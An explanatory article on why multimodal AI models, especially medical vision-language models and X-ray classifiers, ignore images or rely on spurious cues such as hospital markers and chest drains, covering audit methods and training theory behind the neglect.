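# When AI models ignore part of the information they are given

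## What it means for a model to ignore an input

Many AI systems take in several kinds of information at once, such as a photograph and a question about it, a scan and a patient's history, or a question and a document that a search tool has fetched. These systems can give fluent and often correct answers even when one of the inputs has little or no effect on the answers. Much of the evidence concerns vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also receive images, and a good part of it comes from medicine, where scans usually come with text.

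In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, Shi and Tong (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-VL phone photographs of X-ray, CT and MRI scans from 42 people with bone tumours or similar lesions, along with each person's age, sex and a brief history. Patient 27, a 15-year-old boy at a hospital in Xi'an, had osteosarcoma, a bone cancer, in his right thigh bone. His MRI showed a soft-tissue mass nearly 13 centimetres long, and his history mentioned an injury one day earlier. Told to act as a radiologist, the model diagnosed a growth-plate injury, and in one run it described the mass as "acute bone marrow edema and hemorrhage".

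The history seems to have overridden the scans, but Shi and Tong cannot prove this because they did not run the same scans without the history. The model also put the right diagnosis first for at most 12 of the 42 patients in any set-up, so it may have been bad at reading these photographs.

A *channel* is one of the separate inputs a model receives (many papers say "modality"); the boy's scans are one channel and his history is another. A model's *prior* is the answer it would give from the question and its training alone. *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the colour of a banana, which a model can answer "yellow" without any picture. A *grounded answer* depends on the relevant evidence in the input and would change if that evidence changed. "Yellow" is grounded only if the same model would answer "green" when shown a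 picture of a green banana.

A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on the training or test data but relies on something that will not hold where people use the model. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned to rely on their position. Position was a *spurious cue*, a feature that goes along with the answer in the data without being evidence of it. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that could recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal marker on the film, and combined this with the hospital's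 pneumonia rate. The image strongly affected the detector's answers, even though the detector had learned little about pneumonia.

### How an image reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens, the pieces into which software splits a text, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. A vision-language model (VLM) converts pictures into embeddings of the same kind. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Google's Gemma 3, a separate network called an image encoder processes the picture, and a further step condenses the result into 256 visual tokens that sit in the prompt beside the text. Qwen2.5-VL works in much the same way. Its language model receives the image vectors just as it receives the embedding of any other token, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026). Some newer models,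 including Gemma 4 12B, drop the encoder and feed in patches of pixels almost directly. In each case, the language model receives one sequence of visual and text tokens, and training determines how much weight each token gets. Nothing in the design ensures that the visual tokens affect the output. In Gemma 3, the visual tokens cannot use information from a question that comes after them, so the text tokens that follow have to pick out the relevant detail.

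### Using a channel, and having something to use

As a working definition, a model uses a channel if changing the evidence in that channel, with all else fixed, changes the answer in the right direction.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, ran an audit of this kind. They asked a range of models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then repeated each question with another patient's X-ray. In one swap the new patient had the same label for the finding in question, and in the other the opposite label. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical VLM, answered Yes every time, regardless of the X-ray. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when the label stayed the same, so the changes hardly tracked the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues call this model unstable, and the definition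 includes the words "in the right direction" so that instability does not count as use. Four systems did follow the label, changing between 48.4% and 59.5% of their correct answers when it changed, against roughly 18% to 26% when it did not. Even so, they kept about half of their correct answers when the new X-ray showed the opposite, which suggests that use is a matter of degree.

All this concerns the model. Whether the image has anything to add in the first place is a question about the data, and information theory has a quantity for it, the conditional mutual information:

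I(answer; image | text) = H(answer | text) − H(answer | text, image)

"Answer" here means the correct answer, regardless of what the model outputs, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The quantity is how much the image reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after reading the text. *Taming Visual Neglect* (2026) states that the information in both channels together equals the information in the text alone plus this quantity. It is small when the image mostly repeats the text and large when the image shows something the text leaves out. Some answers need both channels at once, which *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) calls synergy. For example, if an old report gives the size of a fluid collection and today's X-ray shows its present size, neither alone shows whether it has grown.

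A model does nothing wrong by ignoring an image that adds no useful information. Sim and colleagues mention a task, sorting Japanese Wikipedia pages into categories, in which human annotators found the pictures more distracting than useful. Their survey also uses the common term "modality collapse" for cases where a model given one input is as accurate as a model given both. This criterion is weak because equal accuracy could mean either that the model failed to use a helpful image or that the image added nothing to the text, in which case I(answer; image | text) is zero.

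Models given identical data can differ in how much of its information they use. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (Ge, Li and Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's error in predicting the accompanying text falls when it sees a real image instead of a plain grey one. For pictures of documents, the error fell by 6% to 8% in small models trained for the study without an image encoder, and by 47% when one of the same language models was given a ready-trained encoder. The documents held the same information in both set-ups, but the models without an encoder had not learned to extract most of it. *Multimodal QUD* (2026) treats a similar difference in error, with and without a scientific figure, as an estimate of the conditional information, though this estimate also depends on how well calibrated the model is.

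### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients each have an X-ray and a note, and the note points to the right diagnosis for 800 of them. One model always gives the note's diagnosis. Another uses only the X-ray and is right 75% of the time, with errors independent of the note's.

| Correct diagnoses | Note is right (800 patients) | Note misleads (200 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the note | 800 | 0 | 800 (80%) |
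| Model that reads only the image | 600 | about 150 | 750 (75%) |

The copier has the highest accuracy, but it is the wrong model for a hospital that wants a check on its notes. It agrees with every note, so it catches none of the 200 misleading ones. If there are only two possible diagnoses, the image reader disagrees with the note on 350 patients, and a doctor who rechecks those 350 could catch 150 of the 200 errors. This assumes that the image reader's errors are independent of the errors in the notes, which is generous. A faint or confusing case may well mislead both the image reader and the person who wrote the note, and then the image reader would catch fewer errors.

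If the two diagnoses are equally common, we can also calculate how much information the image reader's verdict adds to the note. After the note, about 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain per patient, and the verdict removes about 0.12 of them. This is a modest amount, but the copier uses none of it.

GPT-5 behaved much like the copier in a test reported by Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They asked models to sort 1,000 chest X-rays, evenly split between normal and abnormal. GPT-5 scored 0.83 with the X-ray and its text, and 0.83 with the text alone. When they paired each X-ray with text from a patient of the opposite class, its score fell to 0.18, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. It scored 0.67 with the image alone, so it could get some information from the X-rays. The 0.83 score with both inputs didn't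 show how little the X-rays affected its answers when text was available.

### When leaning on one channel is reasonable

In the thousand-patient example, the note and the image reader disagree on 350 patients. The note is right about 200 of them and the image reader about 150. A model that had both verdicts, but no indication of how certain either one was, would do best to side with the note every time. It would score 80%, and its answers would be identical to the copier's.

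So relying heavily on one channel is reasonable when that channel is the more reliable one and stays so where people use the model. If the hospital starts using automatically drafted notes and only 70% of them are right, always siding with the note becomes worse than reading the image. A model that learned this policy on the old notes will still follow it, and the policy is then a shortcut. The model should also take into account how certain the evidence from each channel looks in the case at hand. A 13-centimetre mass should outweigh a line about yesterday's injury, even if histories are generally the better guide.

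Radiologists face the same trade-off. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *MC-CXR* that reading an X-ray together with the clinical history and earlier reports is part of the standard of care, but that such text varies in reliability. It can be out of date, badly summarised or about another patient. They distinguish recognising what is in the image from deciding whether to rely on the image or the text when the two disagree. A model that ignored all text would be hard to mislead, but it would also lose the benefit of reliable text.

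*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V Turbo, now an old model, on 945 picture puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model scored 37% from the image alone and 48% from the text alone, and having both raised its score to 63%. Adding a wrong suggestion from a fictional colleague to the 348 cases it had got right from the image alone cut its accuracy on those cases from 100% to 27%. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians also rely on text, and worry that a support system with the same habit could amplify the human one. A doctor who has read the note may take the model's agreement for a second opinion, even though both are relying on the same note.

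### Neighbouring failures, and ways to tell them apart

A model *misreads* an image when it attends to the image but gets it wrong. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes one cause. The encoder works on squares of 896 by 896 pixels, and when the software shrinks a large or oblong picture to fit, text can become unreadable and small objects can disappear. Gemma 3 can recover the lost detail by cutting the picture into enlarged crops, but this remedy does not help a model that ignores images, because it gives even a sharper picture no weight.

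Ordinary *hallucination* is a separate category, in which the model has an image and adds a detail that is not there. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) reserve the word *mirage* for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The model then gets the whole situation wrong, not only a detail. The categories can overlap in a single answer. When Qwen3-VL described the boy's tumour as swelling and bleeding, it may have misread a blurred photograph, or it may have started from the injury and made up a finding to match. Both would produce the same sentence. *Mirage Probes* (2026) makes the general point that the output alone does not reveal whether an answer came from the image, so one has to compare answers under different inputs.

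Three comparisons are in common use:

- *Removal* takes the image away, or blanks it, and looks for a change in the answer.
- An *image swap* replaces the image with another patient's or another scene's while the question stays the same.
- A *text-only baseline* gives a model the question without the image, to show how much it can score without looking.

Removing the image is the easiest test to run, but it isn't conclusive on its own because the result depends on what a model does without a picture. With no X-ray, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions about whether a finding was present. Its accuracy would therefore collapse on this test whether or not its ordinary answers relied on the right part of the X-ray. Swapping in another X-ray avoids this problem because the model always has a plausible image. But a swap changes everything in the picture at once,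 including hospital markers, so a model that relied on the marker could still pass.

The text-only baseline's score depends as much on the questions as on the model. In the same audit, MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, scored 55.3% overall, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B at 47.9% and Mistral-Small-4-119B at 46.6%. It scored 91.8% on the block of questions where every finding asked about was present, and where answering Yes every time would have scored 100%.

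## Scanner markers, chest drains and other misleading cues in images

A model whose answers depend on the image may still have learned little about the disease, because medical images contain other cues to the diagnosis. Staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed with portable machines, so images from those machines are more likely to show pneumonia. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) with a drain, which then appears on later X-rays. Dermatologists circle suspicious moles in ink. A cancer centre sees more cancer than a community hospital does, and its scanners may give images a recognisable style. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) list several such cues in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, including blur in MRI scans, which can predict Parkinson's disease because the tremor can blur the image.

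These cues result from the disease, a doctor's suspicion of it, or how the patient reached the scanner. In training, a model usually receives only the image and a label such as "pneumothorax", and a chest drain predicts that label well. But because a drain is a treatment for pneumothorax, it doesn't help the model identify untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

### Recognising the hospital

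*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia detector that could recognise hospitals. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Some of this gap probably reflected a real difference in pneumonia rates, since most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines on the wards. Labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

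Most studies of this kind measure performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The detector trained on NIH and Mount Sinai data scored 0.931 on new X-rays pooled from both. Its score fell to 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone, because knowing the hospital doesn't help when all the patients come from the same one. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

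Zech and colleagues also tried a rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient. Its AUC was 0.861. About 91% of the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays were at NIH, so if each pneumonia case is paired with a random other X-ray, the rule orders about 73% of the pairs correctly. Another 25% are ties, which count half, bringing the total to about 0.86.

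Their best evidence that the detector used which hospital an X-ray came from is an experiment in which they controlled the pneumonia rates. They drew 10,000 patients from each hospital and kept the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When they set the rates at 9.9% for Mount Sinai and 0.1% for NIH, the first score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 patients there had pneumonia, but the gap between the two scores clearly widened.

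Covering the hospital's marker would not have solved this, because other parts of the image also reveal the hospital. A separate network trained to name the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped it, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error, and the two groups had different pneumonia rates (41.1% and 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored one department's images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand.

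Early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger cue, because in the kind of training set their developers used, every positive X-ray came from one collection and every negative X-ray from another. A model could get a perfect score by recognising the collection. The University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) reports that when DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such detectors and tested them on X-rays from other sources, accuracy fell by half. Heat maps of the regions that most affected the output often highlighted text markers, image corners and the diaphragm, sometimes instead of the lungs. Models trained on a second collection, from a single region, also lost accuracy on outside data. DeGrave thought that clinical use of these models was rare or nonexistent.

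### Matching the patients and the scanners

If a model relies on who the patient is and where the scan took place, it should fail when the sick and healthy patients are alike in both respects. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, using about 23,600 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They first showed that a network could identify the scanner model from the X-ray with an AUC of 1.00. It predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79, about the same as its 0.78 for fracture. Hospital data alone, such as the scanner and the department, predicted fracture better, with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the X-ray did not improve on that.

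They then compared the fracture X-rays with X-rays of increasingly similar patients who had no fracture:

| How the comparison patients were chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department and other hospital data | 0.52 |

The last figure is no better than guessing. A check that balanced only age and sex would have missed the dependence almost entirely.

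This fracture detector was weak. The software shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced it to ten numbers, so a fine fracture line may not have survived. Badgeley and colleagues used the same procedure to test a much better model, which another group had trained in Adelaide on high-resolution crops of the hip joint. It scored 0.99 before and after matching. This was an easier test, because the Adelaide data had fewer recorded variables to match on and those variables had weaker links to fracture. Still, the result suggests that a model given clear images of the disease, with less to gain from the cue, need not depend on it.

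A model that relies on such a cue can also mislead a careful doctor. Suppose a model raises its fracture score because the patient looks old, and the doctor, who knows the patient's age, raises it again. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent. This combination had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss is small, but the doctor cannot tell how much of the image score is new evidence.

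### Drains, ink and measuring marks

A hospital's imaging style affects the whole picture, but other cues are easily identified objects that researchers can test more directly.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a well-known type of chest X-ray model on the NIH data. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraxes it had missed were in patients without a chest drain. The team then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found drains in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. It therefore did worse on the patients for whom a mistake was more dangerous, since a pneumothorax already treated with a drain is usually harmless but an untreated one can kill.

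Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the finding with a model trained on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Their test sets allow a further comparison. They always used 300 pneumothorax patients and 300 others, and none of the others had a drain. A program that detected drains and nothing else would therefore get the scores in the bottom row:

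| AUC for pneumothorax | All 300 have a drain | Half have a drain | None has a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, tested on CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Same model, tested on NIH data | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Imaginary drain detector | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The model's scores fall from left to right, but far less steeply than the drain detector's. The model had apparently learned something about collapsed lungs but also used the drain as a cue.

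Even this reading needs some care, because the two groups of patients may differ in more than their drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar gap in the Adelaide hip model, which had passed the matching test. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. That gap could arise without any misleading cue, because some subgroups are harder to classify.

A cleaner experiment compares images of the same patient with and without the cue. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, did this with a melanoma detector already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 moles, 107 of them harmless, before and after drawing on the skin with a surgical marker. The detector wrongly flagged 17 of the harmless moles without ink and 58 with it. It also caught all 23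 melanomas with ink, compared with 22 without, as one would expect if ink raised every score. Winkler and colleagues suspect that too many of the melanomas in the training pictures had ink around them.

Cropping out the ink cut the false alarms to 3, fewer than in the pictures that never had ink. So cropping must have done more than remove the ink, perhaps by taking away other distractions or making the mole fill more of the frame. Physician's Weekly carries the abstract of a follow-up in which Winkler's group superimposed scale bars on such pictures. With four of the bars, the network correctly cleared between 0% and 43.9% of the harmless moles.

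Ultrasound offers a natural version of the same experiment, because the operator freezes the picture and then adds text and measuring marks, so only the marks change. Lin and colleagues took 110 recordings of this and compared a model's outline of the organ on the frozen picture before and after the marks were added. The two outlines should have been identical, but their average overlap was between 82% and 95%, depending on the body part. For a model trained on pictures without the marks, it was at least 95%. This suggests that a model can use the marks as a shortcut even when its task is to trace the edge of an organ, where a shortcut might seem useless.

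### Finding a cue that nobody has suspected

These tests work well once someone has thought of the cue. Scoring patients with and without a drain requires drain labels, which hospital records rarely supply in a usable form. *Hidden Stratification* partly solved this with an algorithm that sorts a model's cases into clusters without such labels. It worked for pneumothorax, where 84% of the cases in the cluster with few errors had drains, compared with 17% in the cluster with many. On bone X-rays, it hardly separated patients with metal implants from those without. A clinician still has to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common.

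Testing a model at a new hospital can expose large failures even when nobody suspects a particular cue. A model trained by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, detected fractures on chest X-rays with an AUC of 0.93 on its own hospital's data and 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. But a drop like this does not identify the cue, and differences in labelling or in the patients could account for part of it. The test can also miss a misleading cue entirely, which is worse. Drains accompany pneumothorax in hospitals everywhere, so a model that relies on them may do well at every new site and still fail in the emergency department, as Zech and colleagues point out.

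An image generator can help find possible misleading cues by redrawing X-rays to raise a classifier's score for a disease. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) used 515,704 chest X-rays to build DiffChest, an image generator with a disease classifier attached. DiffChest condenses an X-ray into 512 numbers, from which the classifier computes its scores. The program then shifts those numbers to raise the score for a chosen disease, and the generator uses the shifted numbers to redraw the same patient's X-ray. If the new image for pneumothorax shows a chest drain as well as a collapsed lung, the classifier probably uses drains as a sign of the disease.

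A radiologist went through such pictures and noted drains, catheters, heart-monitor cables and the wires that hold a breastbone together after surgery. Three radiologists then looked for these objects in 303 real X-rays and found them in every patient with an artificial heart valve, 42% of those with fluid around the lungs and 17% of those with a pneumothorax. These counts show that DiffChest was not inventing objects. Han and colleagues also take them as proof that it finds real confounders, but they did not report how often the same objects appear in patients without the disease, and a cue has to be more common in one group than in the other. The method also explains only DiffChest's own classifier, produces pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels, and depends on a radiologist being able to spot what has changed.

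### Cues that people cannot see

Any radiologist would miss some of these cues. Networks can identify a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally cannot. Lin and colleagues found another cue, which the software itself creates. Many networks add a border of zeros around an image, and in a popular set of skin photographs the lesion is nearly always near the middle. Their model learned to treat anything close to the border as healthy skin, so it missed lesions there.

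Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, designed a method called OSCAR for cues of this sort. It starts from attribution maps, heat maps that estimate how much each part of a picture contributed to the output. A single map is noisy, so OSCAR divides the pictures into regions, ranks the regions by importance in each picture and takes the median rank over the whole test set. It does this for three models: the one under suspicion, one that predicts the suspected attribute (such as sex), and one that predicts the disease after training on balanced data. The result is a partial correlation:

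ρ = corr(e_suspect, e_attribute)

Here e is the residual from a linear fit of a model's ranking to the balanced model's ranking. A high value means that the suspect model's ranking shifts away from the balanced model's and towards the regions that reveal the patient's sex.

To test OSCAR, Achara and colleagues trained models to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays, chosen so that all but 50 showed either a woman with fluid or a man without it. The correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how they divided the picture. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions.

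In the same experiments, a simple classifier could read the patient's sex from the internal features of the skewed model with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUC of 0.91. Finding information about sex inside a model is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it for the diagnosis. In the hospital study, likewise, the network that identified the hospital so accurately showed only that the cue was available. The evidence that the detector used it came from the experiment with altered pneumonia rates.

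OSCAR can locate an invisible cue, but someone has to name the attribute and have labels for it. The method also requires enough exceptions to train the balanced model, and images that line up with one another. It can miss a shortcut that affects only a small group of patients. Because it compares regions, it may also have trouble when the cue and the disease occupy the same one, as when a drain lies over the collapsed lung.

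### Newer models

Most of the models in these studies are image classifiers of a kind that was standard around 2018, but the problem has outlasted them, at least in research. Achara and colleagues report similar results with a vision transformer, the type of network inside many current image encoders. They built the link with sex into the data themselves, so their work shows that newer networks can still pick up such a cue but gives little evidence of how often the products used in hospitals do. *Beyond Metadata*, a July 2026 paper, still describes failures that cluster in subgroups because of site-specific artefacts and similar cues, and treats the lack of records needed to define those subgroups as an open problem.

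More training data may not be enough to solve the problem. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased their training set from 4,000 to 24,000 X-rays, the performance gap between patients with and without drains narrowed only from 0.10 to 0.08. Pooling data from different hospitals has mixed effects. Zech and colleagues' two-hospital model did better in Indiana than either single-hospital model, but it scored far lower there than the 0.931 it achieved on its own test data.

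The evidence is even weaker for vision-language models. The image swaps by Lotfinia and colleagues can't show whether a model relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax, because a model that answered "yes" whenever it saw a drain could have done well on them. Scoring the answers separately for patients with and without drains would test this with little extra work, since drain labels already exist for part of the NIH and CheXpert collections.

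## Why training settles on one input

The X-ray detectors learned to use chest drains and scanner styles because those cues predicted the label and were easier to pick up than the disease. The same thing can happen between channels. If a model can quickly fit the training labels using one channel, it may never learn much from the others, even when they are useful.

### Two channels with the same signal

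Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that reduce the error on the training examples. In a linear model with squared error, the step for each weight follows the gradient:

change in weight = learning rate × remaining error × input

Training adjusts the weights on every channel using the same remaining error. Once one channel has brought that error close to zero, the weights on the others stop changing too, even if the model has learned little from them.

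Suppose the right answer is always +1 or −1, and two channels both carry it perfectly. Channel A carries it as +3 or −3, and channel B as +1 or −1. The model multiplies each channel's value by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.05.

| Step | Weight on A | Weight on B | Output when the answer is +1 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
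| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| End | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

By the end of training, A supplies 90% of the output. Either channel could have produced the correct output alone, with a weight of one third on A or 1 on B. However, a model given only B would reduce the error by 5% per step, whereas a model given both channels halves it at each step, mostly because of A. If A indicates +1 and B indicates −1 in a new case, the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, which strongly favors A even though the two channels were equally reliable in training.

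Scale in this example represents anything that makes a channel quick to learn from. Dividing A by 3 would fix the example, but real channels differ in ways that rescaling by a single factor cannot correct.

If B carried information that A lacked, some error would remain after the model had fitted A, and that error would keep changing B's weight. A small linear model would therefore eventually learn from B, but a large network might instead memorise the training examples that A doesn't explain, which would remove the error without using B.

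The gap widens when each channel passes through two layers of its own before the model adds them up, an arrangement called late fusion. Each channel's effective weight is then the product of two weights, and it grows in proportion to its own size, so a small lead compounds. If both effective weights start at 0.001, training ends with about 0.331 on A and 0.007 on B, and A supplies over 99% of the output. If the model instead combines the channels in the first layer, so that they share the second, the split returns to roughly 90 to 10.

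A late-fusion network goes through a single-channel phase, in which it behaves almost as if it had only channel A. In deep linear networks, this phase lasts longer when the network combines the channels in a later layer. It can become permanent when the network has more weights than the data can determine. These results extend to nonlinear networks only in certain settings.

### Greedy learning

In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) proposed that practical networks trained on several channels come to rely on the one they can learn from fastest and do not go on to learn from the others. They called this the greedy learner hypothesis.

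Their networks have one branch per channel, each with its own answer, and connections through which the branches exchange information. To measure how much the colour branch of a video network gains from a depth camera, for example, they replace the information arriving from the depth branch with its average over the training set. The conditional utilisation rate is the share of accuracy that this removes:

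u(depth | colour) = (accuracy with depth − accuracy without depth) / accuracy with depth

In a network that recognised hand gestures, the colour branch depended heavily on depth (u(depth | colour) = 0.63), but the depth branch hardly used colour (u(colour | depth) = 0.01).

At least for handwritten digits, an experiment rules out the explanation that a low rate simply means one input adds nothing to the other. Each example had a grey picture of the digit and a coloured one, and the colour strongly predicted the digit in the training data but not in the test data. A network trained on the grey pictures alone scored 99%, but one trained on both scored 45%. When Wu and colleagues added training steps that favoured the input the network learned from more slowly, the score rose to 91%, which is good evidence that learning speed was part of the cause.

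The hypothesis covers networks that join their branches partway through and minimise the sum of a separate error for each branch. The two-channel example has one shared error instead, but a branch with its own error can still reduce it by borrowing from the faster channel. A joint network can still outperform a single-channel one despite greedy learning. On the gestures, the joint network scored 79.8%, compared with 77.6% for the best single-channel network.

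### Competition from a random start

The channel that training settles on depends on chance as well as speed. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proved the role of chance for a simple late-fusion network that sorts examples into many classes. The network has a one-layer encoder for each channel, adds the encoders' outputs and starts from random weights. In each channel, the signal in a small share of the examples is too faint to identify the class.

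For each class, one encoder's starting weights happen to match its feature for that class slightly better than the other encoder's weights match theirs, after allowing for the strength of the two signals. Early in training, the more strongly a feature is learned, the faster it grows. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the current value, so when a feature that started at 0.010 reaches 1, one that started at 0.009 has only reached 0.083. The larger feature then reduces the training error, and the smaller one stays near its starting level.

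After training, the network makes no errors on its training data, but it fails on new examples when the channel it learned to use for that class is too faint. Suppose 2% of images and 6% of texts are too faint, and the network learned to use images for half the classes and text for the other half. Its error rate would be about 4%, twice that of a network trained on the images alone. A network that used both channels well would fail only when both were too faint, which would happen in about 0.1% of cases if the two were independent.

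Training is usually more likely to settle on the stronger channel, but in the proof the weaker one still has some chance, however large the difference. The result depends on idealised data and a shallow network, and Huang and colleagues say it does not cover models with pre-trained encoders.

### What joint training leaves in the encoders

If training favors one input over another, the neglected input's encoder should perform poorly even when tested alone. Du, Teng and colleagues (2023) checked this in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, using VGG-Sound, a set of videos with sound, and UCF101, a set of clips of human actions. They froze each encoder from a jointly trained network and trained a simple classifier on its output, then did the same with an encoder trained alone.

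| Encoder | Accuracy after joint training | Accuracy after training alone |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-Sound, images | 15.6% | 23.2% |
| VGG-Sound, sound | 43.4% | 45.2% |
| UCF101, images | 75.7% | 77.1% |
| UCF101, motion between frames | 48.1% | 75.0% |

All four encoders were worse after joint training, and one in each pair was much worse. With a different way of combining the channels, the motion encoder fell to 7.7%.

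Du and colleagues explain this with a theorem that assumes a network learns its most predictive features first and stops when the training error reaches zero. A joint network can use the best features of both channels, so it stops sooner and learns no more features in total than a single-channel network would. Joint training also helps in one way, because some features emerge only when the channels are combined. On certain VGG-Sound classes, the joint network's accuracy exceeded the sum of the two separate networks' accuracies. The analysis applies to tasks that can be answered from either channel alone, so it excludes questions about pictures, where the answer depends on the question.

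Burenko and Vetrov (2026) report in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* that the less informative channel often converges first, and joint training then neglects the more informative one. They created such cases by giving one channel fewer distinct images to learn from, which made it converge faster but left it less accurate on new data. Training a separate network for each channel and averaging their outputs worked better than joint training at the same total size, which is consistent with joint training causing the neglect. When one channel was far weaker, a small group of networks did best without it.

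Other work attributes part of the problem to how networks combine their channels. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) traces it to neurons in the combining layers that handle features from several channels at once, and to networks' tendency to prefer simple solutions. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, trained a classifier of humour styles on text, audio and video, with each channel drawing on the others. The text pathway's accuracy fell from 74.9% to 56.4%. The encoders were frozen, so they cannot have deteriorated. But the 56.4% was measured by running the text pathway alone after it had been trained to work with the others, and that mismatch may explain some of the fall.

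### Starting from a finished language model

VLM developers usually take a language model already trained on a vast amount of text and train it further on images with accompanying text. The model therefore has a strong prior before it receives its first image. In the two-channel example, this corresponds to starting with nonzero weights on the text.

Language models use a different error measure from the linear model, but the same reasoning applies. The adjustment towards the correct word is proportional to one minus the probability the model already gives that word. If the question about the banana's colour already makes "yellow" 90% likely, a picture of a yellow banana produces an adjustment of only 0.1. The model can also make most of that adjustment by raising the probability of "yellow" for every banana, without using the picture. A green banana produces a large adjustment, perhaps 0.98,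 but if only one picture in a hundred shows one, these examples have little effect overall.

This part of the theory carries over well because it depends only on training by gradients and on text that already predicts the answer, but much of the rest does not. Neither the language model nor a pretrained image encoder starts from random weights, so text does not gain its advantage by chance, as one input does in Huang and colleagues' proof. The language model also processes image and text together through many layers, whereas much of the theory concerns networks that combine them at the end. Finally, developers train on so much varied data that the model is unlikely to reach zero error by memorising it, the condition under which neglect becomes permanent.

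A pretrained encoder acts like an increase in B's scale, because the language model can learn more quickly from its output. This would help explain why Ge and colleagues' models got more from pictures of documents when they had a pretrained encoder.

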